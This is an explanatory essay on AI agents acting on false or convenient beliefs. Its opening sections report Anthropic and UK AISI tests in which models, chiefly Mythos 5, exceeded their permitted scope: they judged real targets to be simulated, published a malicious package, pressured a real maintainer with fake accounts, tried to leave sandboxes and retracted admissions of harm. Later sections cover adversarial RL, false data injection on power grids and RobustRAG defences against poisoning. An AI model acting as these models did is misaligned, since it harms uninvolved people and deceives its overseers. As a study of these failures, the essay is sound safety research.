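After its target disappeared, the research model reasoned for roughly 50,000 tokens about whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was in a complete replica. Some of the evidence was confusing. The security certificates were authentic, for example, but some replies seemed to arrive too quickly to have crossed a real network.

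The model described 31% of this evidence as pointing to a real system, while separate copies of it that saw each piece by itself described 66% that way. When researchers replayed the deliberation, the model again concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

The model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, proved much less typical. When the researchers restarted the model at the point where it had recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one.

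Researchers also wrote the opening of the AI system's reasoning. The system stopped the attack in every run when the opening said the target was real, in none when it said the target was simulated, and in 14% when it was neutral. The 14% suggests that interrupting the reasoning may have had some effect by itself.

These results are strong evidence that the attack depended on the belief. The model reliably stopped once its reasoning included the statement that the target was real, and it stopped every time when that statement was supplied as the opening. But it seldom reached that conclusion from the evidence it had come across, and it was worse at doing so during the task than when it saw the evidence separately.

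### Mythos 5 and degrees of doubt

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the malicious package on the real PyPI would be a real and unacceptable attack. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the issuers of the security certificates and partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

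The researchers showed each output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic attributes this gap to bias, but part of it has an innocent explanation. The copies saw the outputs without the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. A model that trusted that statement would reasonably treat a realistic web page as part of the exercise. Many of Anthropic's training environments are also simulations, which gives its models some reason to expect another one.

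Even a strong expectation should weaken as evidence accumulates, though. By Bayes' rule,

odds of real after the evidence = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

where each *r* is how many times likelier a piece of evidence is on the real internet than in a simulation. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the internet is real, and each piece of evidence is only twice as likely if it is. Ten independent pieces would bring the odds to about even, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The real evidence was not independent, since one very elaborate simulation could explain a lot of it at once. But the run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, and Mythos 5's answers moved in the wrong direction. When researchers interrupted it shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems as often as 88% of the time. By action 250, the figure was about 15%, and it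 was near zero when the package was published around action 1,400.

Its answers also changed for reasons unrelated to the network. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in an ordinary answer and 27% of the time when researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it conceded some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back in 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1 or 2% at most when researchers asked about it.

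A further test checked whether the attack depended on the belief. Runs were resampled from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, with signs of a real network added. Mythos 5 then said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, much the same as before.

A blunter correction did work. Researchers added a line to the network's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and wasn't a replica. After that, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

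Let *p* be the probability that the target is real, *h* the penalty Mythos 5 assigns to harming a real target, and *g* the value it assigns to making progress on the exercise. Mythos 5 attacks if *p* × *h* is less than *g*. If it stops when *p* is 1, that shows only that *h* is greater than *g*. If it goes ahead when *p* is 0.05, then 0.05 × *h* is less than *g*, so *h* is less than 20 times *g*.

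This calculation depends on the 5% estimate, which Mythos 5 immediately withdrew. But a model that stops only when it is sure it is attacking strangers gives too little weight to the chance that it is. That is a fault in its goal, or at least in how it balances its goals, and better facts wouldn't fix it. A correction test that supplied only the unambiguous line would have missed this fault.

Persistence also seems to have contributed. When researchers inserted a reminder to leave alone any system not named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of runs if the reminder was the latest thing it had read, but stopped in 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. The model's own actions in between had partly overridden an instruction it otherwise tended to follow.

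The interpretability results are weaker evidence, and Anthropic treats them as only suggestive. They come from a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tool's output suggested that the model believed the environment was real. In 4% of the follow-up answers in which the model denied any real harm, the tool consistently produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". But the tool can produce false descriptions, and this one would be accurate for any model writing an argument for continuing, whether or not it believed the argument.

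### Simulated replications

Anthropic had an automated auditor create new simulated tests to find out how common the behaviour was. In one group, models could solve a capture-the-flag task only by going outside the permitted scope. The researchers counted runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. In another group, models working on ordinary programming tasks could finish only by probing or breaking out of a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment.

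| Model | Severely harmful action in capture the flag | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 clearly did the most harm at capture the flag. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did, according to Anthropic's own figures, although Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the most likely to try. The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but several older models did less harm than either of them at capture the flag.

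A third evaluation measured biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, with 12 scenarios run five times each. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Several older models, including Opus 4.6, scored worse, yet Opus 4.6 did severe harm at capture the flag about a quarter as often as Mythos 5. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differed, but it suggests that biased reasoning alone doesn't explain Mythos 5's behaviour.

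The absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often models face impossible tasks in practice. A more basic limitation is that the tests can't show how a model behaves when it wrongly believes that nobody will get hurt. Whenever one of the models did severe harm, it had described at least part of the situation as fake, and it was right about that part because the tests were simulations. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors.

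Replaying the original incidents only partly avoids this problem. From the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined the next step in 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in 100%. In the research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never declined. Each replay covered a single turn, and the newer models had to continue from another model's actions.

### The British investigation

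In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in its own cyber tests. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was standard for its cyber tests at the time. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it (AISI, 2026).

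In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) studied the behaviour in simulated versions of the test. They found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most striking case.

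The Indian Express reports in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that the replications started from a summary of what Mythos 5 had done so far. Researchers then either let it continue or asked it whether attacking would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but Mythos 5 did not attack less often.

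That appears to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped the attack on PyPI. The placement of the information may partly explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest network output, which the model was about to act on, while AISI put its correction in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic's scope reminder also lost much of its effect after three turns. If facts fade in the same way, Mythos 5 may have read the correction and failed to use it later.

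AISI's results are more troubling than evidence of a plain false belief would be, but they don't quite show a model knowingly attacking a real person. Mythos 5 admitted the harm and carried out the attack in separate continuations of the same situation. When it attacked, it often persuaded itself that the target was simulated. Asking about harm may have produced a belief that the model didn't form without being asked.

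Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better. The journalist Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says the two organisations disagree about the cause. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested.

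A better goal and a different belief would produce the same restraint, so restraint alone doesn't show which one a model has. Tests complicate this further because a model that recognises one may conclude that nobody can get hurt, which seems to have made the models in Anthropic's replications more willing to attack. Or it may conclude that someone is watching, which could make it more careful. To distinguish these effects from a change of goal, researchers would have to separately vary whether the model thinks its targets are real and whether it thinks anyone is observing it.

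### When wishes shape beliefs

The correction test works best when a system's beliefs don't depend on what it wants. Engineers can then change P, leave U alone and attribute any change in behaviour to the belief. In motivated reasoning, U influences P, as in the earlier example of an agent that readily accepts a convenient lie about security alerts.

When asked whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real, the research model said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it continued with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by reducing the scope of what it was doing. The model would pass a correction test based on its stated willingness to stop, but that willingness gave outsiders little protection because the model also decided whether the target was real.

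When researchers gave the system only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it attacked none of the real systems, but it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. The correction had stopped one attack without removing the tendency that led to it. A test that ended there would look like a success, so researchers need to let the system keep going and see whether it finds another reason to attack.

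The direction of the errors can also help distinguish a false belief from a wrong goal. According to The Indian Express, AISI found that Mythos 5's faulty justifications never supported the conclusion that its targets were real. A model that was merely confused would sometimes err in that inconvenient direction. But a model that had spent much of its training in simulations might also err in only one direction, because it expected another simulation.

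Changing the incentives but not the evidence could separate these explanations. An expectation learned from training shouldn't weaken just because the model is allowed to give up, but a belief that serves the task might. Anthropic came close to this experiment when it told the research model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty. From the point where the model discovered that its target was down, it then quit within four turns in every run. From the point where it was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40% of runs. These figures measure how often the model gave up, not whether it became more willing to accept that the internet was real.

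Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from partway through training and continued training it on a larger set of alignment exercises. In some of these, the task was impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. Rewarding a model for giving up doesn't teach it whether a particular network is real, so the result suggests that pressure to finish the task had been distorting how it read the evidence. But the exercises may also have taught it to reason more carefully in general, and the scores come from another model's judgement of a small set of simulated scenarios.

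## How far an intact goal limits the damage

Suppose a system's goal really is intact, and an attacker can make it believe anything. The attacker still can't make it do anything, because the system only takes actions that would serve its goal if its beliefs were true. To see what protection this gives, imagine a hospital machine that dispenses a drug. A patient is either normal or deficient, and deficient patients need more of the drug. The values of the possible outcomes, which are invented, are:

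| Action | Normal patient | Deficient patient |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 10 | 4 |
| Double dose | −100 | 10 |
| No dose | 0 | −20 |

If the machine gives probability *q* to the patient being deficient, the expected values are:

standard dose: 10 − 6q

double dose: −100 + 110q

no dose: −20q

The double dose becomes the best choice once *q* passes 110/116, or about 0.948. An attacker who forges a convincing enough test result can therefore get a normal patient overdosed, which lowers the value of the outcome by 110, from 10 to −100.

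But no value of *q* makes it best to give no dose, because the standard dose is worth more than no dose for both kinds of patient. So lying to the machine about whether the patient was deficient couldn't make it withhold the drug.

An attacker might still get the machine to withhold the drug by lying about something else. If the machine also allows for allergic patients, for whom any dose is dangerous, a forged allergy record could be enough. An attacker can deceive a system in more ways when it can represent more possibilities.

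### Dominated actions

Giving no dose is a *dominated action*, meaning that some alternative, or a random mixture of alternatives, does better in every possible state of the world. The definition includes mixtures because an action can be a bad choice under every belief even though no single alternative beats it in every state.

*Rationalizability* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture slides on game theory, gives an example with three options. Top has a payoff of 2 if the opponent plays left and −1 if they play right. Bottom has payoffs of −1 and 2 respectively, and middle has a payoff of 0 either way. If the player thinks the opponent will play left with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 3*p* − 1 for top and 2 − 3*p* for bottom. At least one of these is always 0.5 or more, so middle is never best. Neither top nor bottom alone beats middle in both cases, but tossing a coin to choose between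 them does, with an average payoff of 0.5 whatever the opponent plays.

Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, proved that with finitely many actions and states, an action is best under some belief exactly when it is not strictly dominated. Pearce was studying games, in which a player is unsure what an opponent will do, but the mathematics is the same if the player is unsure about the state of the world.

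Half of the proof is easy. If a mixture of actions beats a given action in every state, the mixture has a higher expected value whatever the probabilities, so at least one action in it must too.

The other half is geometric. Each action is a point with one coordinate for its value in each state, and the mixtures fill the space between the points. If an action is not dominated, no mixture lies in the region where every coordinate is higher than that action's, so a flat surface can separate the mixtures from that region. The tilt of the surface gives each state a weight. These weights, scaled to add up to one, are a belief under which the action is best.

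*Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies* (Zimper, 2005) uses a more general version of this argument to extend the result beyond finite sets to choices such as a steering angle, which can take any value between two limits.

If an attacker can plant any belief, an intact goal rules out only dominated actions. This protects deficient patients fairly well. The worst thing the machine could do to them is give no dose, which is 30 worse than the double dose they need. A false belief can at most lead it to give the standard dose, which is 6 worse. An intact goal doesn't protect normal patients at all, because a double dose is the worst thing the machine could give them, and a false belief can lead it to do so.

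For an agent with many tools, few harmful actions are likely to be dominated. Deleting a company's backups, for example, would be right if they carried malicious software and a clean copy existed elsewhere. Designers can make an action dominated by giving it a low value in every state. If the dispensing machine valued a double dose at −100 for everyone, no lie about a patient's deficiency could make it give one. But deficient patients would then always get the standard dose and lose 6.

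Dean notes that in games with several opponents, the theorem holds only if a player can believe that the opponents' moves are linked. Ruling out beliefs of this kind could help a system that is unsure of several facts. If its software always treats those facts as independent, an attacker may be unable to plant beliefs that justify some actions, even though those actions are not dominated.

### Small lies and large ones

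The dominance result allows for any lie, however extreme. If an attacker can shift a belief only slightly, the size of the shift limits the loss. A common measure of the shift is *total variation distance*, the amount of probability that would have to move between states to turn one belief into the other.

Let P be the true probabilities and *b* the belief the attacker has planted. Let *a\** be the best action under P, and *a*ᵇ the action the system chooses because of *b*. The loss is the difference between their values under P, which splits into three parts:

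EV_P(a\*) − EV_P(aᵇ) = [EV_P(a\*) − EV_b(a\*)] + [EV_b(a\*) − EV_b(aᵇ)] + [EV_b(aᵇ) − EV_P(aᵇ)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because the system chose *a*ᵇ as the best action under *b*. Each of the other two compares the value of a single action under the two beliefs. If *R* is the gap between the best and worst values anywhere in the table, moving an amount of probability from one state to another can change an expected value by at most *R* times that amount. Therefore

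loss ≤ 2 × R × TV(P, b)

In the dosing example, *R* is 110. If the patient is certainly normal and the attacker plants a 0.99 probability of deficiency, the total variation distance is 0.99. The bound is then 217.8, and the actual loss is 110.

That bound is useless, since no loss can exceed *R* anyway. The formula gives a tighter limit only if the distance is below one half. Suppose the patient's true probability of deficiency, given an honest set of tests, is 0.90, and the attacker raises it to 0.96. The bound is then 13.2. At the true probability, the standard dose is worth 4.6 on average and the double dose −1, so the actual loss is 5.6.

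A small lie changes the machine's decision only if the truth was already near the threshold. There, the two doses are worth almost the same on average across patients with the same test results, but a patient who turns out to be normal still loses 110.

### Errors that build up over time

A small false belief can cost a system that acts many times much more than one that acts once. Kearns and Singh's 2002 *simulation lemma* bounds how far an agent can misjudge a policy's value when its model of the world is slightly wrong. The lemma applies to lies about how the world works, such as a false promise of a refund.

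Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, consider an agent that earns between 0 and 1 at each step. A *discount factor* γ makes later rewards count for less, so the most the agent can earn in total is 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, that is 100. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between what the agent expects to happen next and what really will. If the agent is right about the rewards, the original lemma gives

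value error ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

A misjudged step can affect all the rewards that follow it, and the agent can misjudge every step, which is why 1 − γ appears squared. With δ at 0.01, the error can be as large as 99. With δ at 0.05, the limit is 495, but an error that large is impossible when the maximum total is 100.

Lobel and Parr found that the original lemma overcounts. It lets the model misplace another 5% of the probability at each step, so after 20 steps it has misplaced all of it, and then it carries on. They tracked the probability that the model and the real world still have in common. After *t* steps, at least (1 − δ)ᵗ of it is left, which leads to a lower limit:

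value error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

For the same two values of δ, the new limits are 49.75 and about 83.2. No lower limit is possible, because Lobel and Parr also built a case that reaches the limit exactly. In their case, an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step in a state it will never leave. According to its model, it has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward. The position is worth 100, but the agent values it at 50.25. If offered a different position truly worth 51, it would accept and lose 49.

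They also show, by the same three-part argument as in the dosing example, that an agent that plans with a wrong model loses at most twice the value error. With δ at 0.01, that allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100, so the theory guarantees almost nothing over a long task even if every expectation is nearly right. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better guarantees will have to come from changing what the model is trained to get right, because better analysis can't lower the limit.

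Most false beliefs do less damage than this, partly because the damage depends on which states they are about. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma that averages the model's errors over the states the model predicts a policy would visit. Errors about states the policy never visits don't affect the estimate of its value, but they can still affect which policy is chosen. A delivery robot that has been led to believe an open bridge is closed will avoid it and take a longer route every day.

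### When an attacker alters every observation

A phantom pedestrian is a lie about what is in front of the car, and an attacker can tell a new lie of this kind at every step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, built a mathematical model of this situation, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent sees the current state *s* and chooses an action *a*, and the two together determine the probabilities of the next state. In the adversarial version, the agent sees a false state ν(*s*) instead:

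the agent chooses a from π(a | ν(s))

the world moves to s′ according to p(s′ | s, a)

The adversary changes what the agent sees but not the world or the rewards. When the true state is *s*, the adversary may show the agent any false state in a set B(*s*). For a car whose satellite positioning is under attack, B(*s*) might contain every position within five metres of the true one.

Finding the worst attack on a fixed policy is an ordinary decision problem. The adversary's actions are the false states it can show the agent, and its reward is the agent's loss. Designers can therefore calculate the worst case if the problem is small enough.

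Choosing a good policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example that has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". The agent earns 1 for moving in the first state and 1 for staying in either of the other two. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no adversary, the best policy is worth 100 from any starting state. But an adversary that can show the agent any state in place of the true one will show it the second state when it is in the first, and the first state when it is in either of the others. An agent following that policy then always takes the wrong action and earns 0.

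An agent that ignores what it sees and chooses its actions by coin toss earns 50 with or without the adversary. No deterministic policy does as well from every starting state, whereas in an ordinary decision process randomness is never necessary.

| Policy | Value without an adversary | Value with the worst adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy | 100 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 from the first state, 100 from the others | The same |

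Always staying does better than the coin toss from two of the starting states and much worse from the third. No policy is best from all three, so the designers have to decide which starting states matter most.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the loss is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between the agent's action choices when it sees the true state and when it sees a permitted false one. The coin toss has a distance of zero, so it loses nothing. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is 19,802, but the agent can't lose more than 100 in any case. The limit is therefore informative only if that distance is below about 0.005.

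The formula was more useful as a guide to training. The researchers trained agents with a penalty for changing their actions much when the observation changed slightly. A simulated humanoid trained in the usual way scored 5,271 normally and 884 under the strongest attack. With one version of the penalty, it scored 6,624 normally and 6,074 under the strongest attack. In the video game Pong, an attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range cut an ordinary agent's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. A penalised agent scored 21 with or without the attack.

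The altered pixels in these experiments may have triggered the wrong movement directly, like the road marks that make a network swerve, without planting a false belief. The model applies whether or not they did, because it only describes what the agent sees and does. Training an agent to ignore tiny changes in pixels wouldn't stop it braking for a projected pedestrian, since a car should respond to a pedestrian.

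### Later results

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains an agent and an adversary in turn, so that the agent practises against attacks suited to its current policy. It follows up on the 2020 paper, partly because that paper gave no explicit method for solving these problems.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gives a more optimistic theoretical result. If the adversary can only show false states in which the best action is the same as in the true state, some policy is best from every state, with or without the adversary. But this condition excludes the lies that matter most here, which change the best action, such as a false test result that makes a double dose look right or a phantom pedestrian.

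Even where the condition holds, training may not find that policy. Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with training against a strong adversary on simulated robots. A four-legged "ant" trained the ordinary way scored 5,381 normally and −3,107 under the worst attack. One trained against the adversary scored 1,709 normally and 1,648 under the worst attack. They say this is because a strong adversary creates many mediocre policies that training can get stuck on, and they report better results with an adversary whose strength they adjust. The trade-off isn't universal, because the penalised humanoid had improved on both measures.

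Agents in these experiments respond to one observation at a time. An agent with a memory could notice that successive observations don't fit together, but the adversary could also use a memory. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, proved that in some cases no policy is best from every starting state, even if it uses everything the agent has seen. They also developed the first method for finding nearly optimal strategies for the agent and the adversary from a given starting state.

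Researchers tested this on a short stretch of the video game Freeway with two easily confused starting positions. The agent's expected score was 0.857 without an adversary, 0.817 against one when both had memories, and 0.759 when neither did. In a smaller game that the researchers designed, memory reduced the agent's value from 0.25 to 0. The agent made two choices in that game, and an adversary that remembered the first could tailor its lie before the second.

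The method is practical only for short problems so far. On randomly generated games, every two extra steps multiplied the solving time by 20 to 30.

### What an attacker can plant

Real attackers can't plant every belief, so an intact goal often gives more protection than Pearce's theorem guarantees. Suppose one patient in 1,000 is deficient, and the dispensing machine receives a forged test result that it considers 100 times as likely for a deficient patient as for a normal one. Its estimate of the probability that the patient is deficient rises to only about 9%. To raise that estimate to the 0.948 threshold, the attacker needs evidence more than 18,000 times as likely for a deficient patient. Three forged results like the first would be enough if the machine treated them as independent, which it shouldn't if they all came through the same compromised computer.

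The goal determines how certain the system must be before it acts. A weak lie could stop the car in the earlier braking example, but the dosing machine gives a double dose only if it is nearly certain that doing so is right, because a mistake would do so much harm. A system whose goal weighs the harms correctly can be hard to trick into a dangerous action even if it is easy to trick into a cautious one.

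Some researchers limit the attacker's total effort instead of each lie separately. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) adds random noise to what the agent sees, which blurs the difference between true and slightly altered observations. It then calculates the agent's guaranteed minimum performance against an adversary whose total changes over a whole task are limited. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) instead develops bounds for attacks that can move each observation by only a small distance. Such limits suit sensor noise better than forged documents, because it isn't obvious how large a change it is to replace the word "normal" with "deficient" in a medical record.

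### Systems that don't maximise exactly

Real systems also don't always choose the best action given their beliefs. If a system settles for an action that it values at up to ε less than the best one, the middle bracket in the derivation can be as large as ε, and the limit becomes

loss ≤ 2 × R × TV(P, b) + ε

A dominated action may also become possible. For the dispensing machine, the standard dose is always worth at least 10 more than no dose, so the machine will never withhold the drug as long as ε is below 10. If an action is dominated by a smaller margin, a smaller ε can make it possible.

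Language models fit the theory less well because they can state a fact and fail to use it, or let the task influence what they believe, as Mythos 5 seems to have done when it concluded that real systems were simulated. The limit on the loss still holds for whatever belief the model ends up with, but an attacker may not need to supply much of that belief.

An agent can also do less harm if it doesn't always act on its beliefs. Suppose a clumsy dispensing machine acts on its beliefs 70% of the time and otherwise gives the standard dose. If an attacker convinces it that a normal patient is deficient, the average loss is 77, compared with 110 for a skilled machine that always acts on its beliefs. Like the agent that tossed a coin, the clumsy machine does less harm because it uses its information less. For the same reason, it does worse when the information is true. A deficient patient gets an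 average value of 8.2 from the clumsy machine and 10 from the skilled one, so whether more skill is worth having depends partly on how often attackers succeed.

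## How a deceived system can detect or survive the deception

A system can sometimes detect a planted belief by comparing it with its other observations. Electricity grids depend on this kind of comparison. A control centre can't measure everything it needs to know, so its software estimates the state of the grid from many meter readings and then checks how well the readings fit the estimate. The standard simplified model is

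z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of unknown quantities, z is the list of meter readings and e is ordinary measurement error. The matrix H describes the layout of the grid, so Hx is what the meters would show if they were perfect. The software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best and calculates the *residual*, ‖z − Hx̂‖, the discrepancy that remains. If the residual exceeds a threshold τ, the software raises an alarm.

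Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe an attack, which they first reported in 2009, that passes this check. The attacker picks any error c and adds Hc to the readings. The estimate then shifts by exactly c, and the discrepancy doesn't change:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

Suppose two meters measure the same quantity and both correctly read 100. The best estimate is their average. If an attacker raises one reading to 120, the estimate becomes 110 and each reading differs from it by 10, which the software can detect. If the attacker raises both to 120, the estimate becomes 120 and there is no discrepancy, because accurate meters would give the same readings if the true value were 120.

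An attacker may need to falsify only a few meters. In simulations of a grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually plant a chosen value for one quantity by falsifying 10 of them. Each quantity directly affects only some of the meters, so a false value has to be consistent only with those. The attacker also has to know the grid's current layout, which power companies guard closely. The layout changes with maintenance and breakdowns. The simulations used a linear approximation that is less accurate for large grids, and an experienced operator might still notice something odd.

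Even meters that no one has tampered with never agree perfectly, so the threshold has to allow for some error. Engineers can set it by deciding how many false alarms they will accept. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, software that checked the grid once a minute would raise about 14 false alarms a day. A higher threshold would produce fewer, but would let an attacker shift the estimate further without being detected. If the two-meter system tolerates a residual of 3, an attacker can raise a single meter by about 4.2 and shift the estimate by 2.1 without setting off the alarm.

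Cars that combine several sensors have a similar weakness. In late fusion, the software can match a LiDAR detection to a camera detection if their bounding boxes overlap enough in the image. Khan and colleagues describe "frustum attacks", developed by Hallyburton and colleagues, which keep the false LiDAR data consistent with the camera's view. A phantom object that passes this check may seem more credible than one that only one sensor detected.

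### How many false sources a system can tolerate

If two meters disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Adding a third meter and taking the median solves this if only one is wrong. With readings of 100, 100 and 120, the median is 100. But if two meters falsely read 120, the median is 120 and the accurate meter looks broken.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) derives the general rule for linear systems. Suppose an attacker controls up to *q* sensors, always the same ones, and can make them report anything. Software can recover the true state if and only if every pair of different states would produce different readings at more than 2*q* sensors.

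To see why, suppose states A and B produce different readings at only 2*q* sensors. If the truth is A, the attacker can make *q* of those sensors report what they would report in B. If the truth is B, the attacker can make the other *q* report what they would report in A. The full set of readings is the same in both cases, so no analysis can tell them apart. Detecting an attack without correcting it is easier, because the two states need to differ at only *q* + 1 sensors.

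A system can therefore never correct false readings from half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all linear systems can correct any number below half, meaning that a system chosen at random would almost never be an exception. Power grids are not chosen at random, and in the grid with 1,122 meters, two states often differ at only about 10 meters, so five false readings can be enough to make the true state impossible to determine.

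Watching a system for longer can help, because a difference that one sensor misses at first may later reach another, but it stops helping after as many steps as there are quantities in the state. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings can take impractically long, so Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that may correct fewer attacks. They also prove that if some controller can keep the system stable despite the false readings, the true state can be worked out from those readings, so designing a better controller doesn't get around the limit.

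A system should count sources that an attacker can falsify together as one source, however many separate devices there are. Three sensors that send their readings over the same cable are effectively one sensor to someone who controls the cable. Documents that copy the same press release have the same problem. Suppose each of three sources has a 10% chance of being false. If they are independent, at least two are false 2.8% of the time. If two of them copy the third, all three are false 10% of the time, and they always agree. Similarly, the 150 or so websites of the Pravda network should count as much closer to one source than to 150.

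Designers also have to decide what the sources must agree on. A collision is much worse than a needless stop, so a car should drive on only when its sensors agree that the road is clear, even though it will then stop more often for projected images of pedestrians. If it instead needed two sensors to confirm a pedestrian before braking, a projected image would rarely stop it, but an attacker could hide a real person by blinding one sensor.

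### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies a form of majority voting to retrieved documents. An ordinary RAG system puts all the passages into one prompt, where a false passage can affect how the model interprets the others. The paper's defence, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately, so that a false passage can corrupt only one answer, and then combines the answers.

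For multiple-choice questions, the system counts the answer each passage supports as one vote. Suppose it retrieves ten passages, one of them false, and the other nine give six votes to answer A and three to answer B. The false passage can raise B to four, but A still wins. False passages can't change the result if the winner's lead among the other passages is larger than the number of false ones.

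Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. In the short-answer tests, a keyword had to appear in at least a fifth of the answers or in three of them, whichever was fewer. If all ten passages produced an answer, a keyword had to appear in two, so a single false passage couldn't introduce a new word. If only five did and the model answered "I don't know" to the rest, a keyword had to appear in only one.

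Xiang and colleagues can also prove that some answers are safe. For each question, they work out every final answer an attacker could cause by inserting a given number of passages with any content. If all of those answers are correct, they certify the question. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows how the defence works, so it is much stronger than showing that the defence survived known attacks.

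The RobustRAG tests used 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a dataset about recent news, and mostly allowed for one false passage in ten. RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and 38% were certified. An ordinary RAG system answered 69% correctly, with none certified. Across the experiments, RobustRAG cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG and prompt injection from over 90% to about 10%.

RobustRAG therefore didn't reduce accuracy in that test, although a difference of two questions in 100 means little either way. Its main weakness there was that nearly half of its correct answers had no guarantee. It also has to run the model about eleven times per question instead of once. Because the model reads each passage alone, it can't easily connect facts from two passages when a question needs both. For the same reason, RobustRAG should resist InceptionRAG, the attack that splits a false claim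 between two documents.

A voting method works only if the useful, accurate passages outnumber the false ones. In the original PoisonedRAG test, nearly all the retrieved passages were false, so a vote would have chosen the false answer. Voting also can't help an agent that finds only one relevant entry in its memory. It helps most on well-documented subjects, where planted text already has to compete with the most other passages for retrieval.

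### When agreement is a warning sign

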